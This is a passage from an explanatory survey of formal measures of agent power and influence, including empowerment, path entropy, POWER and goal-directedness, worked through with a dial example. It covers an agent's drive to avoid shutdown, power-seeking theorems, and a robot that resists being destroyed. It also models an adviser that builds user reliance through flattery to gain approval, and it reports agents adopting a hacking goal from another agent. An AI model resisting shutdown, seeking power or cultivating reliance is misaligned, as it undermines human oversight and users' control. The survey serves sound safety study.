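If the dial is broken and lands on a random position whatever the agent does, its future has 3 bits of entropy, but the agent has zero influence over it. The table compares this dial with three others, all starting from a known position.

| Dial | Entropy of where it stops | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Works, and the agent turns it at random | 3 bits | 3 bits |
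| Works, and the agent always returns it to 0 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Broken, and lands at random | 3 bits | 0 |
| Welded in place | 0 | 0 |

Path entropy and mutual information can each be high or low whether the other is high or low, so neither can replace the other. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once you know the action, but path entropy doesn't. For the broken dial, that uncertainty is all 3 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues likewise say that empowerment measures intentional control and leaves out variety that comes from passive diffusion.

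A longer horizon widens the gap. If the broken dial lands on a new random position every second, its path entropy reaches 30 bits after ten seconds, and the agent still has no influence.

### Adding hunger and death

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the *maximum occupancy principle*, according to which agents try to keep moving through as many different actions and states as possible. The value of a state is the expected total, over all future steps, of

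α H(action) + β H(next state, given the action).

Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. The weights α and β set how much the agent values variety in its own choices and randomness in their results, respectively. The researchers prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that varies smoothly with a path's probability, gives more credit for less likely paths, and adds up from step to step.

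Values now differ between states because the agent can die. Moving uses energy, food restores it, and an agent that starves or gets caught enters an *absorbing state*, where it can only stay. This state has a value of zero, so the agent tends to avoid it even without an explicit goal of surviving.

This tendency is a matter of degree. With α = 1, β = 0 and actions that have predictable results, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that does nothing and one that kills it. At each step, it presses the fatal button about 17% of the time with γ = 0.9 and about 3% of the time with γ = 0.99.

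In richer environments the behaviour can look purposeful. A simulated mouse that maximized path entropy lured a cat around an obstacle to clear the way to its food, going clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent that maximized path entropy kept swinging the pole from side to side, within a limit of 36 degrees. Agents that maximized empowerment, or a reward for survival, mostly held it near upright. Keeping the pole from falling is therefore weak evidence that a system is maximizing path entropy, since agents with other objectives do it too.

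Noise is a problem here too. The researchers added a room in which the agent moved randomly regardless of its actions. Agents with a positive β could be drawn to this room, but those that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food in it.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) tested the principle with α = β = 1 in a small world where one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. Every optimal agent takes that action with probability only 1/3. The policy formula gives this figure if the alternative has one bit of pure noise, which doubles the alternative's weight. Empowerment did no better in another of their examples, where agents that maximized it chose a display they could control instead of a one-time chance to learn whether an alarm would ever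 ring.

Most of the 2024 experiments set β to zero, which removes the reward for noise but still gives the agent credit for options that have no effect. For example, someone choosing among eight turns of a welded dial has 3 bits of action entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that making β negative approximates empowerment. With α = 1 and β = −1, the working dial correctly scores 3 bits and the broken one zero, but the welded dial still scores 3 bits.

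### Is death a low-entropy state?

The survival instinct depends on giving death a value of zero. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that a real organism's death increases entropy, because its body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings. An agent that simply maximized entropy should therefore be drawn to death. Kiefer argues that the modeled agents avoid it only because the model already separates the agent and its actions from everything else, which implicitly requires the agent to continue to exist.

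In the two-button example, suppose that after death the remains keep changing at random, with 2 bits of entropy per step, and that this entropy counts fully. With γ = 0.9, the agent now presses the fatal button about 72% of the time. It chooses by the same method as before, so the change comes entirely from how death is described.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) discuss Kiefer's comparison and agree that the treatment of terminal states acts as an implicit survival drive. They extend the principle to agents that can't see everything. Their agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners and must visit a source to learn whether it has food. It roams when it has plenty of energy and heads for food when its energy is low.

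The researchers compared the occupancy agent with one based on *active inference*, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and try to reduce their uncertainty. When the two agents were matched for randomness of action and lived about equally long, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away, so its result is only weak evidence about empowerment itself.

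### A measure of steering or a possible drive?

Path entropy can also describe an observer's uncertainty. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, treat the 2013 principle as an assumption that we know as little as possible about which future path an agent will take. In their example, eight agents choose between two doors. Four paths lie behind one door and one behind the other, but nobody knows which door is which. Treating all paths as equally likely gives a 17% chance that all eight agents choose the same door, compared with 0.8% if each agent tossed a coin. This prediction doesn't require the agents to maximize anything.

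Orderly group behaviour doesn't require foresight. In Andrecut's *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), agents wander at random on a grid and stop when they touch at least two others. Their clusters span the grid once agents fill about 46% of it, compared with 59% when agents are placed at random and don't move. Andrecut attributes this to an entropic force, although the stopping rule alone may explain much of it.

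Path entropy is at least coherent as a description of a drive. Developers could train an AI system to maximize it, and the system would presumably tend to avoid shutdown for the same reason that the simulated mouse avoids the cat. An evaluator could test for this drive by checking whether a system gives up reward to keep more options open. The test would show what the system prefers, but a system with that preference might still have very little power.

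Path entropy fails as a measure of steering even when someone can calculate it exactly. Suppose one AI agent copies a ten-digit number from the operating system's random number generator into a log that nobody reads, which adds about 33 bits to the entropy of the future. A second agent deletes a company's customer database every time it runs, and this adds no entropy. Measures of diversity have also done poorly on language-model agents.

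## Does wide influence mean that an agent can reach its goals?

Empowerment and path entropy count an agent's possible futures, whether or not the agent would want any of them. The alternative is to measure how well the agent could do at each of a collection of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

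### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues represent a goal as a *reward function*, which gives each state of the world a number. The *optimal value* of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there if it acts perfectly, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Averaging the optimal value over many reward functions shows how useful the state is to an agent whose goal we don't know. They then make two corrections. They leave out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change, and they rescale the total so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. The result is

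POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R is the reward function, V* is the optimal value and E averages over reward functions.

Suppose each of the dial's eight positions has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent that can set the dial anywhere and leave it there will pick the position with the highest reward. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so the agent's POWER is 8/9. If the dial is welded in place, the agent gets that position's reward, which averages 1/2. The broken dial that lands at random also gives a POWER of 1/2, although its path entropy is as high as that of a working dial turned at random.

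Each doubling of the number of positions an agent can reach adds one bit of empowerment, but adds a smaller amount to POWER than the doubling before it. An agent that can reach two positions has a POWER of 2/3, and one that can reach four has a POWER of 4/5. Going from one position to two adds 0.17 to POWER, while going from four to eight adds only 0.09.

The scores also depend on which reward functions we average over. If one random position is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, the working dial scores 1 and the welded one scores 1/8. If every reward function gives 1 to position 0 and nothing to the others, a dial welded at 0 gets the maximum score. For this reason, Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that POWER fails to distinguish control from luck.

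Assuming that the agent acts perfectly is also a strong assumption. A perfect agent has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform random rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has learned to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6. Unlike objective empowerment, this version describes the agent's skill as well as its position. However, it requires knowing what the agent would do for every goal in the collection.

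### What the power-seeking theorems show

Turner and colleagues used their definition to study whether agents tend to seek power. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the three states makes entering the room best. If the four rewards all differ, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the ways to arrange them. The theorems generalize this argument. Under certain conditions, if the futures that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the futures that follow another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

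Seeking POWER isn't always optimal, though. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a route to three possible end states has a POWER of 3/4, and a quicker route to two of those states has a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the quicker route is optimal two times in three.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these results give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for other people and the law would stop Thorstad from robbing a bank even with no risk of being caught. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems don't establish the third claim, and Turner and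 colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their results cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe.

Thorstad also objects to counting arrangements of rewards, because designers don't choose rewards blindly. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour robbing or insulting an old lady over helping her, but that doesn't help us predict what a decent person will do. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that doing so may be hard.

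These objections concern what agents will want, so they don't affect POWER as a measure of what an agent could do. Another of Thorstad's examples does. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The states might differ in how many sheep the agent counts. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland over staying in the world. If Dreamland has 100 states and the agent can stay in any of them, its POWER with uniform random rewards is 100/101, higher than that of the agent with full control of the dial. Sensible people would say that the agent in Dreamland has no power at all. To get that answer, we have to decide which differences between states matter to anyone, and averaging over random rewards was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

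Many situations can't be clearly ranked by how much power they give an agent. If one dial can reach positions 0 to 3 and another can reach 4 to 7, which one gives more power depends on the agent's goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds that options often can't be ranked, so a general tendency to seek power predicts little about what an agent will choose. The tendency predicts more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

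### Counting the goals a person can attain

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states, such as all states where the person is at home. The person's *capability* C(g) for goal g is the probability that they reach g when pursuing it, reduced by a constant factor for each step of delay. Without that discount, capability is the same as attainment. The calculation uses a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, so it can account for their mistakes.

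*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Under these axioms, every goal counts equally, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. A person's power across two unconnected games is the sum of their power in each. Power also increases if some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so choosing between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than choosing between two coin tosses. This last property requires ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

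A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power. With one goal for each position and no discount for delay, the working dial scores 3 bits and the welded one scores 0. The faulty dial that ignores the turn half the time gives each goal a capability of 9/16, so with ζ = 2 it scores log₂(8 × (9/16)²) = 1.34 bits.

Individual power accounts for a person's mistakes, so it can fall when empowerment rises. Suppose a robot offers someone a menu of k options, and the person is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, individual power peaks at 1.1 bits with about six options, when the person chooses correctly 60% of the time. With 100 options, the person chooses correctly only 7% of the time, and individual power falls to about −1 bit. Empowerment, which does not account for mistakes, would rise to 6.64 bits.

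Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems should try to increase a combined score for everyone's power over time, without maximizing it too hard. In their toy models, a robot with this goal asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. In most cases, it also lets people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help.

### From attainment up to empowerment

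Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connected attainment to empowerment in November 2026 through a quantity they call *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that happens afterwards, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. If a person is equally likely to want any of eight dial settings, and sets a working dial to the one they want, goal revelation is 3 bits.

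Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

*Realised influence* is the information that passes from the person's actual actions to what follows, added up step by step as in the closed-loop version of empowerment.

Realised influence can't exceed empowerment. Empowerment is the most information that any way of choosing actions could send, and the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have, is one of those ways.

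**Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence.** The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so an observer can't learn more about the goal than those actions pass on. The usual proof that information can't grow as it passes along a chain fails here, because people react to what they see. Suppose the world is pure noise and a person's only action is to announce whether the first state matched their goal. The states alone reveal nothing about the goal, but together with the announcement they do. Counting influence step by step, always from earlier actions to later states, avoids the problem.

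**The floor can't exceed goal revelation.** Suppose that no outcome satisfies more than one goal, that no goal is already met at the start, and that all N goals are equally likely. An observer can then guess that the person's goal was whichever one came true. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. If it is wrong with probability e, a result called Fano's inequality limits how uncertain the observer can still be. The observer would need at most h(e) bits to learn whether the guess was right, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If it was wrong, they would need at most log₂(N − 1) more to learn which other goal it was. The observer started with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so they must have learned at least

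log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

The floor is this expression with e = 1 − 2^I/N, where I is individual power. When ζ = 1 and there is no discount for delay, e is the average failure rate. If people succeed no more often than a random guess would, the floor is zero.

For the faulty dial, e is 7/16 and the floor is 3 − 0.99 − 1.23 = 0.78 bits. This equals the dial's empowerment, so all four quantities in the chain are the same. They match because the dial's errors are spread evenly over the other positions. In most systems, some of the quantities differ.

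### The agent that always succeeds

Like the agent that always returns the dial to 0, an agent that always sets it to a known goal has no realised influence, even though its attainment is 1. The same holds over many steps if the goal and the states so far determine each action. An observer who knows the goal and has seen those states can then predict each action, so every term in the sum is zero.

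If the observer knows only that the goal is one of eight, the same behaviour scores 3 bits. The agent has become no more influential. The score has risen because the observer is now uncertain about the goal, and the outcome resolves that uncertainty. In general,

realised influence = goal revelation + influence that the goal doesn't explain.

The last term comes from exploration, mistakes or deliberate randomness. For an agent that pursues its goal deterministically, it is zero.

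The table compares four agents at a working dial. The starting position is known, each of the eight positions is equally likely to be the agent's goal, and empowerment is 3 bits for all four.

| What the agent does | Goal revelation | Influence the goal doesn't explain | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the dial to its goal | 3 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Sets it one step past its goal | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
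| Turns it by a random amount | 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Always sets it to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

The first three agents all have 3 bits of realised influence, although one always succeeds, one never does and one succeeds by chance. Training an AI system to increase its realised influence for a known goal would train it to act randomly.

The number of different things an agent does also limits how much the outcome can reveal about its goal. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, the outcome can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal, however reliably the agent succeeds.

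### High empowerment with no attainable goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how much empowerment can differ from attainment with an example in which a robot decides which controls work. A person stands in a hall with four doors and a board of seven switches. The person has three moves and wants to enter one of the four rooms.

If the robot turns on the switches and locks the doors, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each move. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, so empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. But the person can't enter any room, so attainment is zero for every goal, and so is revelation.

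If the robot instead unlocks the doors and turns off the switches, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third move, or stay in the hall. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, so empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, lower than with the doors locked. Yet the person can now reach any goal with certainty, and revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would still lock the doors. With more switches and more moves, the empowerment advantage of locking them can be made as large as we like.

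POWER, which averages over random reward functions, also wrongly rates the switchboard above the unlocked doors. The person can leave the switches in any of 2⁷ = 128 settings, so with uniform random rewards for every state and γ close to 1, the switchboard's POWER is 128/129, or 0.99. With the doors unlocked, the person can end up in any of five places, so POWER is 5/6, or 0.83. Individual power gives the right answer, with 2 bits for the unlocked doors and minus infinity for the switchboard, but only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. If someone cared about the pattern of switches, the answer could change.

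### A scrambled interface

Suppose a person wants one of two things and has a button for each. Each button works 90% of the time, and failures look the same for both. An observer learns the person's goal only when the button works, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Attainment is 0.9, and the floor on revelation computed from it is 0.53 bits.

Now suppose the wires are swapped, so that each button delivers what the other used to. If the person keeps pressing the same buttons, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal 90% of the time, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so attainment and the floor both drop to zero.

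The same argument works for any number of goals, provided that before the rewiring, pursuing one goal never attains another, and that the rewiring gives each goal the outcome of a different goal. Mutual information doesn't depend on which outcome goes with which goal, so no formula based on revelation alone can guarantee any attainment. Rewarding an AI assistant for increasing revelation would not favor the correct wiring.

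In practice, a person would probably notice the swap and start pressing the other button. That would bring attainment back to 0.9, so the person can still succeed with the scrambled interface. The failure comes from judging success by information alone while the person's behaviour stays fixed. The person would find it harder to correct for the swap if the wrong outcomes appeared months later or if they never found out what the system had done.

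### How often do the measures disagree?

The switchboard and the swapped buttons are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a person could choose among eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any of the outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce that goal.

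The inequalities must always hold, and they did in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor were in 41.8%.

These figures are much better than chance, which would give 2% with 50 states. The state with the highest floor also tended to rank high for revelation, at the 96th percentile on average. But the simulation made agreement more likely because it had no useless switches or swapped wires. Agreement on how to rank the states also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes increased. A realistic computer system has far more of both, so empowerment is likely to be a poorer guide to attainment there than in the simulation.

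### A floor that logs can supply

The floor based on Fano's inequality requires that goals don't overlap, and calculating it requires the person's chance of success at goals they may never have tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor that avoids both requirements. It uses two averages from records of real interactions. P is the proportion of interactions in which the person met the goal they were pursuing, and K is the average number of listed goals that an interaction met, intended or not.

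The derivation uses the KL divergence:

1. Goal revelation is the KL divergence between two distributions over pairs of a goal and an outcome. In one, each outcome comes with the goal that the person was actually pursuing. In the other, it comes with a goal picked at random from the list.
2. Reduce each pair to a single yes or no: did this outcome meet this goal? Throwing away detail can't increase the KL divergence.
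3. With the actual goals, the answer is yes with probability P. With random goals from a list of N, it is yes with probability K/N.
4. So revelation is at least the KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions:

P log₂ [P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)].

Suppose there are 16 equally likely goals, people meet their own goal 90% of the time, and an interaction meets two of the 16 goals on average. A random goal would then come true 2/16 = 12.5% of the time. The floor is

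0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.125) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.875) = 2.56 − 0.31 = 2.25 bits,

out of a possible 4. If the success rate fell to 50%, the floor would be 0.60 bits, and at 12.5% it would be zero, because people would be getting what they wanted no more often than by chance.

The floor rises again below 12.5%, because consistent failure is informative, as it was with the swapped buttons. If people never met their own goal but the system still met two others on average, the floor would be about 0.19 bits. Anyone who uses the floor to monitor a deployed system therefore has to check that P is above K/N.

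P, the success rate, already measures attainment, and the formula adds a comparison with chance. A system that always meets everyone's goals, whatever they ask for, has P = 1 and K = N, so it scores zero. The hard part in practice is knowing which goal each person was pursuing. Inferring those goals from what the system delivered will make the success rate look better than it was.

### Power exercised through advice

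Unlike the agents discussed so far, which act on the world directly, an AI system that only gives advice has no effect unless someone follows it. This is why many early proposals for safe AI restricted a system to answering questions. Oberman defines power for such a system in terms of *reliance*, ε, the probability that a person follows its advice in each round. With probability 1 − ε, the person does what they would have done anyway.

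The adviser's power is the furthest that its messages could move the person's actions and their results away from the default. Oberman measures this distance by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose a person would return the dial to 0 if left alone and follows advice a quarter of the time. An adviser that recommends setting it to 4 moves 25% of the probability from 0 to 4, so its power over one step is 0.25. In general, this one-step power is at most ε.

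Oberman defines the person's power as what they can guarantee for each thing they might value, whatever the adviser says. Here the person can guarantee only a 75% chance of reaching 0. Even if the adviser has always recommended 0 and the person has always succeeded, nothing stops the adviser from recommending 4 tomorrow. Oberman links this to the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people lack freedom if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

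Neither definition requires averaging over random goals. But the person's guarantee assumes that in rounds when they don't follow the advice, their choices don't depend on it. The model doesn't cover someone who hears "turn left", infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

Reliance can also grow with use. In Oberman's model,

ε next round = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly a message builds it. Flattering messages might have a high η. An AI system that maximizes users' approval may then have a reason to invest in reliance, if people who rely on it more also approve of it more.

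Whether building reliance raises total approval can depend on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose that reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade, and that approval rises one for one with it. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and closes 1% of the gap to full reliance. The adviser counts each round 95% as much as the one before. One such message at the start raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. Over a session of 15 rounds, these gains add up to 0.097 after discounting, which is less than the 0.1 lost. Over 16 rounds, they add up to 0.102. If the adviser keeps no memory between sessions and reliance returns to zero, the best policy never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

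If the relationship could continue indefinitely, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, stopping when it reached about 47%. The person could then guarantee their preferred result in only 53% of rounds. No single message would have moved the person's behaviour by more than their level of reliance at the time, so checking individual messages would not reveal a problem. Measuring reliance once, before deployment, would also miss the increase.

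A permanent cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, but small effects can still accumulate. Suppose reliance stays at a cap of 5%, and in every round the adviser pushes the person towards a bad state that they can't leave. After 50 rounds, the person has a 92% chance of being in that state.

Advice can also increase what people attain. A person turning the dial in the dark reaches 0 one time in eight. If an honest adviser can see the dial, a person who always follows its advice always succeeds. But the success rate that person is guaranteed, whatever the adviser does, falls from 1/8 to zero, because a hostile adviser could make them fail every time. Oberman accounts for this by subtracting a credit for actual help from the person's overall loss. Estimating either the lost guarantee or the credit for a real chatbot would require knowing the default distribution,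 which is what its users would have done without it.

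## Can steering be measured when the system's goal is unknown?

An evaluator needs the agent's preferences to compute Yudkowsky's score, and at least a list of goals to compute attainment. The evaluator may have neither, and the operator's instructions may not supply them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not from a person.

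We could try to infer the goal from what the system does, but every behaviour fits some goal. If the dial stops at 5, we can say that the system's goal was 5 and credit it with 3 bits of optimization power. We could do the same for any other position, even if nobody had touched the dial. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

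### A goal has to shorten the description

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that we should infer a goal only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens. For example, if 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string, someone could suggest that a mind wanted that string. But stating that goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so it doesn't shorten the description.

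Listing the dial's resting positions from ten trials also takes 30 bits. If the dial stops at 4 every time, an observer can instead name the goal once, in 3 bits. That saves 27 bits, minus the bits needed to say that there is an agent with a goal. If nobody touches the dial, the observer has to name a new goal for each trial, and the saving disappears.

Yudkowsky adds the condition that no description without goals works better. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads adds nothing. Goals become useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not its intermediate steps. This depends on the observer, since a mind that could model a human brain in full detail might not need goals to predict what a person does.

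### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* introduced, measures how much it helps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function u over their results.
2. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, from the worst to the best.
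3. For each level, take the most random policy that reaches it. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, meaning the one that gives them the highest average log probability.
5. Subtract the average log probability that purely random choice would give them. The difference is the score.

For a single decision, the policies in step 3 choose each action a with probability proportional to e^(βE[u|a]), where E[u|a] is the action's expected utility. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises above zero, the policy picks the best action more often, and as β falls below zero, it picks the worst more often.

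Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese has utility 1 and no cheese has utility −1. The best prediction comes from the policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which has β = ln 2. Its average log probability is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits.

Random choice gives −1 bit, so MEG is 0.28 bits (0.19 nats in the paper's units). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

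Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, which avoids the problem with Wentworth's bits. The baseline is an agent that acts at random, so nobody has to work out what the world would be like without the agent.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because the same utility function predicts its behaviour equally well with a negative β. The researchers suggest that anyone who dislikes this could put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

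### Searching over utility functions

When the utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of possible utility functions. The table gives the average score per turn of the dial, first for the goal of resting at 0 and then for any utility function of the resting position.

| What the agent does | MEG for resting at 0 | MEG, goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 0 | 0 |
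| Turns it by a random amount | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches 0 half the time, otherwise lands evenly elsewhere | 0.60 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Always returns it to 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Always sets it to 4 | 0.19 bits | 3 bits |

The zeros in the last column show that the search doesn't find a goal in everything, but they depend on which variables the utility function can use. If it can also use how far the agent turns the dial, the agent that leaves the dial alone scores 3 bits, because a goal of turning it by 0 steps predicts its behaviour perfectly. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score in this way. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little. An agent's score may also be misleadingly low if it cares about a variable that nobody thought to include.

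The figures in the table also assume that we know the agent's policy. If we see only one trial, some utility function predicts the result perfectly, so even the random turner appears to score 3 bits. Yudkowsky's method would subtract 3 bits for specifying that goal. MEG subtracts nothing, so an evaluator needs many trials. The researchers mention penalizing complex utility functions as another way to avoid such trivial goals.

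A theorem about intermediate goals shows that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. An evaluator may therefore find evidence of a distant goal before the outcome occurs.

For a sequence of decisions, the algorithm starts with a guess for β and predicts the system's behaviour. It raises β if the system achieves a higher expected utility than predicted and lowers it if the system achieves less. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts that too. The search may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound.

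The researchers tested this on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. In one experiment, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction from the corner, and scored the best policy for each version. The scores are totals in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

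| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG, goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Larger goals are easier to reach, so reaching them is weaker evidence of aiming at them. The values in the last column stay high because the best policy moves toward the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that policy well. In the first row, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the actual reward, which suggests that the search missed the best one.

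In the other experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes acted at random. When it acted at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 nats for the actual reward and 26.1 with the goal unknown. At 90%, both scores were close to zero. The gap at 10% probably arises because, under MEG's assumptions, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, while this agent was just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

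### A thermostat can score higher than a power station

MEG measures how consistently a system aims at something, and the score grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that chooses once a minute whether to have the heating on or off, and always picks the better of the two for its target temperature, scores 1 bit a minute, or 1,440 bits a day. An AI system that decides once whether to shut down a power station can score at most 1 bit.

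An agent can also score high on MEG when each of its decisions has only a tiny effect. If one of two buttons raises the chance of rain by one in a million, an agent that always presses it scores the full bit for the goal of rain. The score is guaranteed to be zero only if the buttons have no effect on the rain. An evaluator worried about power would therefore also need a measure of influence, such as empowerment.

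### Comparing two ways of generating policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed an alternative in October 2024 that doesn't require a candidate goal. They compare how likely a policy is to arise under different ways of generating one:

- pick a policy at random
- pick a reward function at random, then a policy that is nearly optimal for it
- do the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives almost no reward in most states, so that a good policy has to look further ahead

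The score is the probability of the policy under a more goal-directed method, divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one.

On the dial, a deterministic policy is a list of eight turns, one for each starting position. There are 8⁸ such lists, and the first method makes them equally likely. If the second method gives each resting position a random reward and always picks the optimal policy, it can produce only eight lists, each of which sends the dial to one particular position from every start. Each has probability 1/8. The agent that always sets the dial to 4 therefore has a ratio of (1/8)/(1/8⁸) = 8⁷, or about two million, which is 21 bits. MEG gives the same eight decisions a total of 24 bits, and the difference is the 3 bits that Yudkowsky's method subtracts for specifying the goal.

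Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If it gives the more goal-directed method probability c, the ratio is c/(1 − c). In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed in place less often and kept more states within reach, which fits the power-seeking results of Turner and colleagues.

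Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a small unit of text), and others from only one random token in each sequence. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell these versions apart, even after the models were fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It placed models that learned from ten tokens between the two. The activations therefore carry traces of how a model was trained, but learning from fewer tokens is only loosely analogous to pursuing a distant reward.

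### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or any food, and it might want it now or later. Its behaviour in one maze may fit all of these goals. With two mice, each one's best move can depend on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

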